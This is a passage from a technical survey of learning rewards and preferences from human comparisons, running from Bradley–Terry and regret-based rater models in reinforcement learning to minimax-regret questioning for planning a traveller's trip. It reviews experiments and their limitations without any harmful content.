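Ji and Chen assumed that a person's rating standard stays roughly constant for five seconds. They compared every pair of ratings within each run of ten consecutive ratings, which gave 45 comparisons per run, and recorded a tie if two ratings differed by less than 0.1. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model for each person. In a second version, they took a vote of all 50 models on every pair and used the vote shares as labels to train a new reward model.

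Once the people had left, the agents went on training with these reward models for another 15 to 50 minutes. For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, the individual models worked better than direct prediction of the ratings. For all 50 people, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Voting gave the best results for both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a reward that experts had designed.

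People made the judgements here, but nobody compared two clips. The method also treats disagreement as noise, which is reasonable when everyone wants the agent to find the treasure. In a game where players like different styles, though, a vote would hide those differences. The reward models also stopped changing after the people left, so agents that trained for much longer might have found loopholes in them.

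Raters can also say why they prefer one option. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator where a vehicle drives around obstacles to a goal. People answered 350 comparisons and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the researchers added its score to an ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

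The results in the table use a weight of 0.2 for the human reward. The last column shows how often three raters preferred the agent's route. The raters did not know which method had produced each route.

| What the reward model learned from | Reached the goal | Preferred by raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons, with a penalty on large or abrupt rewards | 81.7% | 81.8% |
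| All of these | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the comparisons helped a great deal, but adding a simple penalty that needed no extra human effort helped more. The plain reward model may have produced erratic rewards, which either addition could have steadied. People made all the judgements, but the final test had only three raters and the study used one simple driving task, so it does not show that reasons are worth collecting in a real game.

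### AI models as judges of racing

Sony's agent GT Sophy drives better than the best human players in the realistic racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. Experts spent a long time designing its reward, which has to balance speed against avoiding collisions and following the rules of the sport. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to automate most of this work in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They gave a language model a one-sentence goal, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, and it wrote ten reward functions in code.

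The system trained five agents, each with a different reward function written by the language model. A second AI model, which can interpret video, then compared every pair of agents using footage and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model ranked them. A researcher watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments, which the language model used to write the next ten reward functions. After four rounds, the team trained a final agent at full length. The team used preferences to select a reward function that the designer could read, instead of using them to train a reward model.

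To check the AI judge, ten people who knew the game compared some of the same pairs. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with them 74% of the time. The people saw only video, but when the AI judge was also limited to video, its agreement with them fell to 63%. Its success therefore depended largely on the simulator's data about the cars' movements.

The researchers ran each version ten times. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

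| Version | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The AI judge could replace people in choosing between agents, but without a person's comments, the driving in most runs became more reckless. Each run used only four comments, but they came from one of the researchers, and a game designer with less expertise might not do as well. The main tests also used only one car on one track. The same system produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted round corners, which nobody had tried to train in this game before, though the team ran each of these only once.

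Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in a study at the games company Electronic Arts, used no comparisons. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, a language model adjusted the weights of a racing agent's existing reward function, using a written goal and statistics from the previous round. The share of successful laps rose from 12% to 74% after one adjustment and to 80% after five. A human expert with the same information reached 94% on the fourth attempt, then fell to 26% on the fifth after changing the weights too much. This approach suits a goal such as fast, clean laps, because speed and time off the track measure it well. There is no comparable statistic for a scenic waterfall, so a designer who wants one still needs a person to judge the images.

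## What people judge when they compare two stretches of behaviour

The Atari systems relied on the assumption that a rater prefers the segment in which the agent collects more reward. This total, called the segment's *partial return*, leaves out how promising the agent's situation was at the segment's start and end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead prefer the segment with the lower *regret*, which measures how much worse the agent's actions were than the best available ones. If researchers fit a reward model under the wrong assumption, the rewards it learns may not be the ones the rater had in mind.

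### Partial return and regret

Let R(A) be the partial return of segment A. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model with partial returns as the scores:

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ is the logistic function.

Regret requires two more quantities. V(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from situation s until the task ends. Q(s, a) is the highest total it can expect if it first takes action a. The regret of an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the sum over its actions, and the model predicts

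P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

When chance plays no part in the task, most of the terms cancel, leaving

regret(A) = V(start) − [R(A) + V(end)]

Regret therefore includes the partial return, but it also counts how much the agent's prospects changed during the segment.

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point and the task ends at a goal five steps away. The best possible total from the start is −5.

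| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible total from the end of the segment | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose the first segment 50% of the time. The regret model predicts about 98%.

The same thing happens in chess or football, where the reward arrives only at the end. Nearly every clip has a partial return of zero, so the usual model predicts that people's preferences will split evenly between a fine attack and a blunder. Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads straight for a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The partial return is higher for the first clip, because only the scrape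 lowers the reward.

The models agree if both segments start in the same situation, both run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions if the conversation ends after the answer.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

A preference model is *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments, made by raters who follow the model exactly, would determine which policies are best. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model always has this property. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is the best available, so the segments that no other segment beats show the best actions in every situation.

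If raters judge by partial return, their preferences may not be enough to determine the best action. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. A rater who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from these answers whether to gamble. A rater who judges by regret would prefer the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, even if the agent lost, and the safe option when the prize is 9.

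As with other scores, one could in principle estimate the size of the prize from how often the rater makes mistakes. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater would choose the safe outcome over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11 and once in 8,100 if it were 9, and nobody could collect enough comparisons to notice the difference.

Mistakes do not help with tasks that can end early. In the five-step example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step changes it from −1 to +1. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal the change, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. In small grid tasks that could end early, Knox and colleagues found that partial return performed catastrophically unless they corrected for this. Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. The regret model does not have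 this problem, because adding the constant changes which actions are best and therefore which choices the model predicts.

Tasks may also have a *discount factor*, a number that makes later rewards count for less. If each segment is a single step, partial return is the same whatever the discount factor, so comparisons provide no information about it, even though changing it often changes the best policy.

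### The delivery game

These proofs do not show how people choose, so Knox and colleagues recruited people through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game. In it, a van crosses a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each move took away 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface. Coins added a point and roadblocks took one away. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the game. People learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

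The table shows how well each model predicted held-out preferences. The loss is the cross-entropy used to fit reward models, so lower is better.

| Model | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them very well. The losses correspond to giving people's answers a probability of roughly 54% under partial return and 57% under regret. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because each answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

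Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more, which partial return alone cannot explain. The game was a fairly demanding test for the regret model because Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find.

The researchers then learned reward functions from the same data. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but with about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them. In 100 randomly generated versions of the game, simulated raters followed whichever model the learning program assumed, and the regret model did better at every amount of data.

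This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward within a segment. But it comes from one small game whose rewards the researchers had taught to all the participants. Someone watching a robot or an unfamiliar video game may find it much harder to judge what each position is worth.

### The case for partial return

Partial return is much easier to compute than regret. To predict a choice by regret, a program has to compute the best possible result from each situation under the current estimate of the reward, and that estimate changes throughout training. For the delivery game, Knox and colleagues approximated these values with a set of policies prepared in advance. This is harder in a large task, such as training a language model for long conversations.

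The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best action. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) objects that in a complicated task raters may have no idea which action is best. It proposes a model between the partial-return and regret models, in which a rater considers the partial return plus a rough guess of how well the agent will do if it carries on as it has been. A rater who sees an agent walking away from the goal can expect it to keep walking away, without working out the best route. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it on human choices.

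Partial return and regret can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins, so regret favours not buying one, while partial return favours buying the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they judge.

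### Mistaking advantage for reward

Partial return has also worked well in practice, for Atari agents and chat assistants. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explain how it could work well even if people judge by regret.

Suppose people do judge by regret, and researchers fit a number to each step so that the totals predict people's choices. These numbers approximate each action's *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is its regret with the sign reversed, but the researchers believe they are rewards. In the five-step example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

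An agent that uses exact advantages as its reward still learns the best policy. Its highest possible total is zero, which it gets only by always choosing the best action. It may learn faster, because every mistake immediately earns a negative reward. In simulated grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

The arbitrary constant can still cause trouble. Adding 1.5 to every step makes a step towards the goal worth 1.5 and a step away worth −0.5. An agent that steps forward and back gains 1 point on each round trip, so it will never finish. If every loop loses points, the agent instead tries to end the task, even when it should keep going.

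Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated learned advantages as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, whether the best loop gained or lost points correctly predicted which agent did better.

One remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, where every step is worth zero. This moves the advantages of the best actions closer to zero, but not all the way. Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. It also requires no reinforcement learning, but it makes sense only if people judge by regret.

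The same argument suggests another way to understand the training of chat assistants. A reply can affect the rest of a conversation, yet developers usually train the assistant to maximise the score of each reply separately. This ignores the later effects if the score is a reward, but is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes them. Interpreting the score as an advantage requires raters to consider how a reply will affect later turns. Knox and colleagues did not test whether raters do this, since all the preferences in their experiments were simulated.

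### Changing how raters answer

Researchers can try to make people's choices fit a model, instead of looking for a model that fits the choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted to change how people turned the game's rewards into choices, without changing the rewards.

In one experiment, people saw each segment's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use it. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. A third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The version targeting partial return asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the version targeting regret asked which path reflected better decision-making.

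The researchers also tested whether training in the delivery game carried over to judging a spaceship's path in a game with different rewards. The table compares each group with a control group.

| Change | Target model | Did choices fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity shown | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Quantity shown | Regret | Yes | Yes |
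| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Regret | Not clearly | Yes |

Showing people the quantities worked, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward and would not need to ask for people's preferences. Training people and rewording the question are more practical.

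Training people to judge by regret did not change their choices in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game was too tiring. People in this group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the other trained group's choices fitted partial return.

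Oddly, the learned reward improved in the new game even though people's choices had not clearly changed. The researchers judged improvements in the learned reward from performance curves, without a statistical test. Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the quantities. The last column is therefore weaker evidence than the column about people's choices.

By contrast, training people to follow partial return in the same game made the learned reward worse, even though their choices fitted the model much better. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Choices that follow a model faithfully can still leave out information the agent needs.

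Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would judge each path by its outcome, including luck. Choices moved significantly towards the regret model, which excludes luck, but not significantly towards the intended model.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions. Judgements of outcomes show that winning the lottery is better than losing, while judgements of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. A program would learn more from both kinds of judgement than from either alone.

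### Learning without a reward for each step

Under both partial return and regret, a comparison provides information only about a segment's total. If a five-step segment should total 5, a model could give each step 1 point, or give one step 9 points and each of the others −1. Both predict the same choice but would teach an agent very different things. Deciding which steps deserve the credit is called *credit assignment*, and it is hard when there are few comparisons.

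Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid using the individual numbers. Their method first learns an advantage for each step, following the regret model, but then uses only each segment's total A. It trains a policy to imitate all the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the weight

exp(A/λ)

With λ = 1, actions from a segment with a total of 2 count about 7.4 times as much as actions from a segment with a total of 0. A smaller λ concentrates training on fewer segments. In the main tests, λ was set so that training effectively used about a tenth of the data.

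PAWS was tested on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door, with 500 simulated preferences. The table shows average success rates.

| Method | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating all the data equally | 57% |
| Weighting each step by its own advantage | 63–67% |
| Best competing method | 74% |
| PAWS | 78% |

With 50 preferences, PAWS succeeded 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 40% to 44% with weights for individual steps. Ten people compared 50 pairs for each of two other tests, opening a door and pressing a button. In the door task, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and the best competing method succeeded 77% of the time. In the button task, the difference was two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

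The data suited PAWS because the segments came from four policies that ranged from poor to expert, so most were good or bad throughout. PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, even when some are excellent and others terrible. Taranovic and colleagues expect that weighting individual steps would probably work better if the quality of actions varied randomly within segments.

SP3O trains the policy from human preferences without fitting a reward or an advantage. It shows the same pair of segments to many raters and inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the share who prefer each segment into a gap between the two. It then makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely, by an amount that depends on the gap, and limits the size of each policy update.

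The length of the segments involves a trade-off. Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is will be at most

√(L log(2/δ)/N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) ν

L is the length of each segment, N is the total number of steps shown to raters, γ is the discount factor, and ν is the largest error in a rater's guess about what happens next. Longer segments make the guess matter less, so the second term shrinks. But the same N steps then make up fewer segments, so the first term grows. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the number of steps raters could see, which is consistent with the formula.

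In three simulated robot tasks with long episodes, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat methods that compared whole episodes. However, the simulated raters had a large advantage over people because their answers took into account the rewards the agent collected after the segment ended. The method also needs more than 11 million answers for one training run with 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, at 50 answers per pair.

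Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using sentences as segments and a toxicity classifier as the simulated rater. SP3O did better than a version of DPO that generates new text during training, and about as well as P3O, an earlier method that compares whole responses. With longer responses, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods slowed down.

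*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) assigns credit to each step without estimating the size of the gap between attempts. The agent makes eight attempts from the same starting point. At chosen moments, a rater compares what happens from then on in every pair of attempts still in progress. An action gets credit according to how often its attempt wins these comparisons. Comparing all the pairs at every tenth step worked about as well as comparing them at every step, with a tenth of the comparisons. Because the attempts must share a starting point, the method needs a simulator that can restart.

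This method also can give the wrong result when outcomes depend on chance, because it counts only wins and losses, not their size. Suppose one action always gives 0, while another gives 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise. The second action wins nine comparisons out of ten, so the method ranks it higher, even though it loses 1.1 points on average.

In most of the tests, simulated raters based their answers on the true reward. Yu compared the method, which trains an agent directly on comparisons, with training an agent on a reward model learned from the same comparisons. In a moon-landing game, the reward model accounted for only about 70% of the comparisons, and its agent scored 205, against 262 for the agent trained directly. In the simulated running task, the reward model accounted for 99% of the comparisons, and its agent did at least as well as those trained directly.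 Both approaches scored far below an agent trained on the true reward.

A small experiment replaced the simulated rater with a language model. The lander had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement that isn't part of the game's reward. Agents in all five runs learned to finish there, but they landed in only 27% of attempts, compared with 92% when a simulated rater answered from the true goal. Early in training, nearly every attempt ended in a crash, and the language model was little better than chance at judging which of two similar crashes was less bad.

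## Learning a person's preferences over plans and decisions

The raters in the previous section judged past behaviour, whereas people judge a plan before it is carried out, and often they are the ones who have to follow it. The aim is therefore usually to learn what one person wants by asking as few questions as possible.

### Why plans are hard to compare

There are usually too many plans to list. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) describes a journey with three legs and ten ways to travel each leg, which gives 1,000 plans.

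Plans also differ in many respects at once. A 2009 tutorial, *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences*, compares a holiday at a four-star hotel near a beach in Cuba, with a health club and breakfast, to one at a five-star hotel in the centre of Barcelona with four swimming pools. Each is better in some ways, and a person may not know how much each difference matters to them.

A person's preference about one part of a plan may also depend on another part. For example, a traveller may want a hotel near the airport when flying, but find the same hotel inconvenient when arriving by train.

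### Ways to represent preferences

A traveller planning a short trip to another city can fly or take the train, stay near the airport or in the centre, and book a room with or without breakfast.

An *additive utility function* gives each choice a number and adds the numbers up. If flying is worth 5, a central hotel 3 and breakfast 2, a trip with all three is worth 10. This is compact: the three-leg journey needs 30 numbers instead of 1,000. But the difference in value between two hotels is then the same however the traveller arrives, so the function can't represent someone who prefers the airport hotel after a flight and the central hotel after a train journey.

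A *generalised additive* utility function solves this by giving numbers to small groups of choices. The traveller's function might score transport and hotel together, then add 2 for breakfast:

| | Airport hotel | Central hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight | 10 | 7 |
| Train | 1 | 5 |

With large enough groups, this form can represent any utility function, but larger groups need more numbers.

People may find it easier to make statements than to supply numbers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1999), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, work with statements that hold when everything else is equal. The traveller might make three:

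- Flying is better than taking the train.
- After a flight, the airport hotel is better.
- After a train journey, the central hotel is better.

These statements are enough to rank all four combinations. A flight with the airport hotel comes first, followed by a flight with the central hotel (from the second statement), the train with the central hotel (from the first), and the train with the airport hotel (from the third). The ranking implies that transport matters more to the traveller than the hotel, although the traveller never said so.

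Now suppose the traveller adds that breakfast is better than no breakfast. The best plan is still easy to find by choosing the transport first, then the hotel that suits it, then breakfast. But if that room is sold out, the statements do not determine whether the traveller should give up breakfast or the airport hotel. *UCP-Networks* (2001) attaches utilities to conditional statements, which resolves such cases. With the numbers above, flying and staying at the airport without breakfast is worth 10 and staying in the centre with breakfast is worth 9, so the traveller should give up breakfast.

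Unlike the approaches above, Son and Pontelli's language can express preferences over the whole course of a plan, using the terms *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until*. The traveller could ask never to call a taxi, to have coffee at some point, or to stay on trains until reaching the coast. These are preferences rather than goals. Every acceptable plan must reach the city, but a plan without coffee is acceptable if the traveller can't afford it.

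Preferences often conflict, so the language also lets people rank them. Of two plans, the better one satisfies the highest-ranked preference on which they differ. For example, walking to school is better than taking a taxi if saving money ranks above saving time, and worse if it ranks below. A utility function can express trade-offs that such a ranking cannot, such as being willing to pay £20 to save an hour but not to save five minutes.

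### Learning from the plans a person chose

Writing out such preferences by hand takes a lot of work. Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, instead learn them from a record of what a person did, without asking any questions.

A *hierarchical task network* breaks a task into smaller tasks until only actions remain. The probabilistic version gives each way of breaking down a task a probability, and Li and colleagues treat a higher probability as a stronger preference. In their example, a person travels by train with probability 0.8 (buy a ticket, get in, get out) and by bus with probability 0.2 (get in, buy a ticket, get out). The person could also get there by hitch-hiking but loathes it, so the network cannot produce that plan.

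The learning method comes from linguistics. It treats plans as sentences and actions as words, and looks for a grammar that could have produced them:

1. The program finds the pair of neighbouring actions that occurs most often, such as getting in and getting out, and replaces it with a new symbol. It repeats this, with a special rule for repeated patterns, until every plan reduces to a single task.
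2. It finds the most probable way to derive each recorded plan from the grammar and counts how often each rule appears. It sets the probabilities to match these counts, and repeats the step until they settle.

When learned from 100 plans by a simulated user who had to deliver packages, the network produced plans in nearly the same proportions as the user did. But its rules have no conditions, so it cannot generally learn a preference such as taking trains rather than planes in Europe.

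A more serious problem is that people often do what they can rather than what they would like. Suppose the traveller took the train on 80 of 100 trips and flew on the other 20. The method described so far would conclude that they prefer the train by four to one. But suppose a flight was possible on only 20 of the trips:

| Options | Trips | Took the train | Flew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train only | 80 | 80 | – |
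| Train or flight | 20 | 0 | 20 |

We can't tell from the first 80 trips whether the traveller prefers trains to planes, because they had no choice. On the 20 trips where they had a choice, they flew every time.

Li and colleagues therefore estimate the odds between two plans from situations where both were possible. They assume these odds stay the same whatever else is available, as they would under the Bradley–Terry model. In the table, the odds are 20 to 0 in favour of flying. Adding one imaginary choice of each kind, as in Coulom's method, makes them 21 to 1.

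The same assumption makes it possible to compare plans that were never available together. Suppose that someone who could fly or take the train flew three times and took the train once. When they could take the train or cycle, they took the train five times and cycled once. Simple counting makes the train the favourite, with six trips out of ten. To *rescale* the counts, the program multiplies the first pair by 5, so that the train has a count of 5 in both groups:

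| | Flight | Train | Bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple count | 3 (30%) | 6 (60%) | 1 (10%) |
| Rescaled weight | 15 (71%) | 5 (24%) | 1 (5%) |

Flying is now the favourite, and the program can learn a task network from the rescaled weights. If two groups of plans have nothing in common, the program keeps them separate and may return "unknown" when comparing them.

Li and colleagues' published procedure pools situations before rescaling whenever one set of options contains the other. This is a weakness here because "train or flight" contains "train only", so the procedure would pool all 100 of the traveller's trips and produce four to one again. Keeping the two situations separate avoids this.

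One experiment tested rescaling on simulated users, with the plans a user liked least being possible most often. The program then had to choose which of two plans the user preferred. It scored 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, so guessing would average zero.

| Simulated task | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivering packages | 0.342 | 0.847 |
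| Mining gold | 0.605 | 0.706 |

For randomly generated users with many recorded choices, the program without rescaling did slightly worse than guessing. The experiment, which involved no real people, was designed to show the problem at its worst, so rescaling would probably help less in ordinary life.

Rescaling also requires a correct list of what was possible. If the program counts a flight as possible when the traveller could not afford it, the original error returns. The method also assumes that people's preferences do not adapt to their options. As a counterexample, Li and colleagues mention the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

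### Asking questions to reduce worst-case regret

A program that can ask questions does not have to wait for informative choices. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, keep track of every utility function that is consistent with a person's answers so far. For each plan *x*, they calculate the worst-case regret, which is the most the person could lose by following *x* instead of the best plan:

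worst-case regret of *x* = max [*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*)]

The maximum is over all the remaining utility functions *u* and all possible plans *x*′. The program recommends the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. If that regret is still too high, it asks another question.

Suppose the traveller now has three complete plans to choose from. Utility runs from 0 for the worst imaginable trip to 100 for the best, and earlier answers have narrowed each plan's utility to a range. The next question is whether the flight is worth more than 60.

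| Plan | Range | Regret now | Regret if the answer is no | Regret if the answer is yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight | 40–80 | 30 | 30 | **10** |
| Train | 60–70 | **20** | **5** | 20 |
| Night bus | 10–65 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

For now, the train is the safest recommendation. In the worst case, it is worth 60 and the flight is worth 80, a regret of 20. If the traveller answers no, the flight is worth at most 60. The best alternative to the train is then the night bus, which could be worth 65, so the train's regret falls to 5. If the traveller answers yes, the flight becomes the recommendation, with a regret of 10.

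Asking about the night bus would not help, even though its range is the widest. Whether its value is in the upper or lower half of that range, the train would still have the smallest worst-case regret, which would still be 20.

Ideally, the program would calculate how much each possible question would reduce the regret and ask the best one. That takes too long in large problems, so Boutilier and colleagues tested faster rules. Under *halve the largest gap*, the program asks about the number with the widest range, here the night bus. This rule is guaranteed to reduce the regret eventually, but the program can ask many questions about irrelevant details. Under *current solution*, the program considers only the recommended plan and the rival that could cause the greatest loss, and asks about the number with the widest range in those two plans.

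In small random problems, the current-solution rule reduced regret almost as fast as the exhaustive method. The researchers also simulated people choosing a rental car, with a utility function of 150 numbers. After 80 questions, worst-case regret had fallen from about 18% of the best option's utility to less than 2%. In a simulated house purchase, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Halving the largest gap reduced regret much more slowly in the rental-car problem.

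Computing each question for the rental cars took 83 seconds on average, but stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were almost as good. A simpler rule took a tenth of a second and worked nearly as well. It asks about the widest range within two plans, the one with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility.

The main advantage over choosing questions by information gain is that the program needs only ranges, not a probability for every utility function. It can also guarantee that the person will lose no more than a stated amount. The drawback is that the program is cautious, because it gives a far-fetched utility function as much weight as a likely one. *UCP-Networks* notes that asking the best single question each time can also miss a useful series of questions if no question in the series reduces the regret by itself.

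The same framework allows comparisons, in which the program asks the traveller to choose between the recommended plan, here the train, and the alternative that could cause the most regret, here the flight. If the traveller prefers the train, recommending it can no longer cause regret over the flight. Boutilier and colleagues expected this to work well but did not test it. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) later showed that the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the person to choose from, if the program looks only one question ahead.

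### A planner that asks only when unsure

The methods above assume that a program can search all possible plans once it knows what the person wants. In harder planning problems, the search needs guidance too. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner that asks an expert for advice during the search.

Their planner also breaks tasks into smaller ones. Whenever there are several ways to do this, it tries each for a few steps and gives it the score

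1/*D* + 1/*L* + *A*

*D* is the number of goals still unmet, *L* is the length of the plan so far, and *A* is the number of pieces of advice for this option minus the number against it. The planner converts the scores into probabilities and requests advice if their entropy is above 0.5.

Suppose the train and the flight look equally good. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69, so the planner asks the expert, who might reply that the train is better than the plane for journeys under 500 kilometres. This answer adds 1 to the train's score and subtracts 1 from the flight's. The train's probability rises to 88%, the entropy falls to 0.37, and the planner continues. It also stores the rule for later decisions about short journeys.

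The researchers compared a planner that asked for advice when unsure with planners that got all the advice in advance, asked at random moments or got no advice. They used 12 standard types of planning problem, including card games, moving blocks and routing lorries, with ten minutes for each run. The planner that asked when unsure solved the most problems and found the shortest plans on average in all 12.

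Its questions also produced more useful advice. When advice given in response to a question applied to a decision, it changed that decision 86.88% of the time, compared with 77.17% for advice given in advance. The difference was largest in the card game Freecell (92% compared with 71%) and almost disappeared in two other types of problem. Advice given in advance can concern situations the planner never reaches, or recommend what the planner would have done anyway.

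Das and colleagues acted as the expert themselves, so the results do not show that other people could answer the questions. They also measured success by how quickly the planner found a plan and how short the plan was. These measures are reasonable for moving blocks, but a traveller may not want the shortest trip. The planner also treats the advice as good and has no way to check it.

### What people find hard about the questions

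Most people would find little meaning in a question such as "Is this flight worth more than 60?", where 0 is the worst imaginable trip and 100 is the best. Decision analysts instead use a *standard gamble*, asking whether the traveller would rather have the flight for certain or a 60% chance of the best trip and a 40% chance of the worst. If the traveller chooses the flight, analysts infer that they value it at more than 60. Boutilier and colleagues prefer this form because people compare options instead of judging a number. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) also uses questions about a few features at a time, so that people do not have to think about whole plans.

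The gamble still requires the traveller to weigh probabilities, and the program interprets the answer by assuming that they do so by averaging utilities. *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) cites strong psychological evidence that people systematically depart from this. For example, someone who dislikes any risk of the worst trip may choose the certain flight even if they do not think much of it. The program would then overestimate the flight's value, although the actual choice between a flight and a train may involve no gamble.

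Wrong answers are a particular problem for worst-case regret, because each answer permanently rules out some utility functions. Suppose the flight is actually worth 75, but the traveller misunderstands the question and answers no. The program then recommends the train and guarantees a loss of at most 5, although the real loss could be 15. It cannot detect the mistake, because its questions cover only values inside the remaining range, so no later answer can contradict an earlier one. The simulated people in the tests by Boutilier and colleagues never made mistakes.

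Comparing whole plans is more natural, but people may not notice every difference. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) models raters who notice only some features of the two options. If the traveller looks only at the hotels, a program that assumes they also considered the transport will learn something false about their preference for flying. The model gives each feature a separate weight for each question, and that weight is zero if the person ignored the feature.

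People also have limited patience for answering questions. They may accept eighty questions when buying a house, but few would answer that many to rent a car. In user studies, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) found that people did not want to make extra effort when it seemed unnecessary, and that they found it helpful to explore how their preferences affected the desirability of different outcomes. A long series of questions chosen by the current-solution rule may be efficient, but it does not by itself let people explore this.

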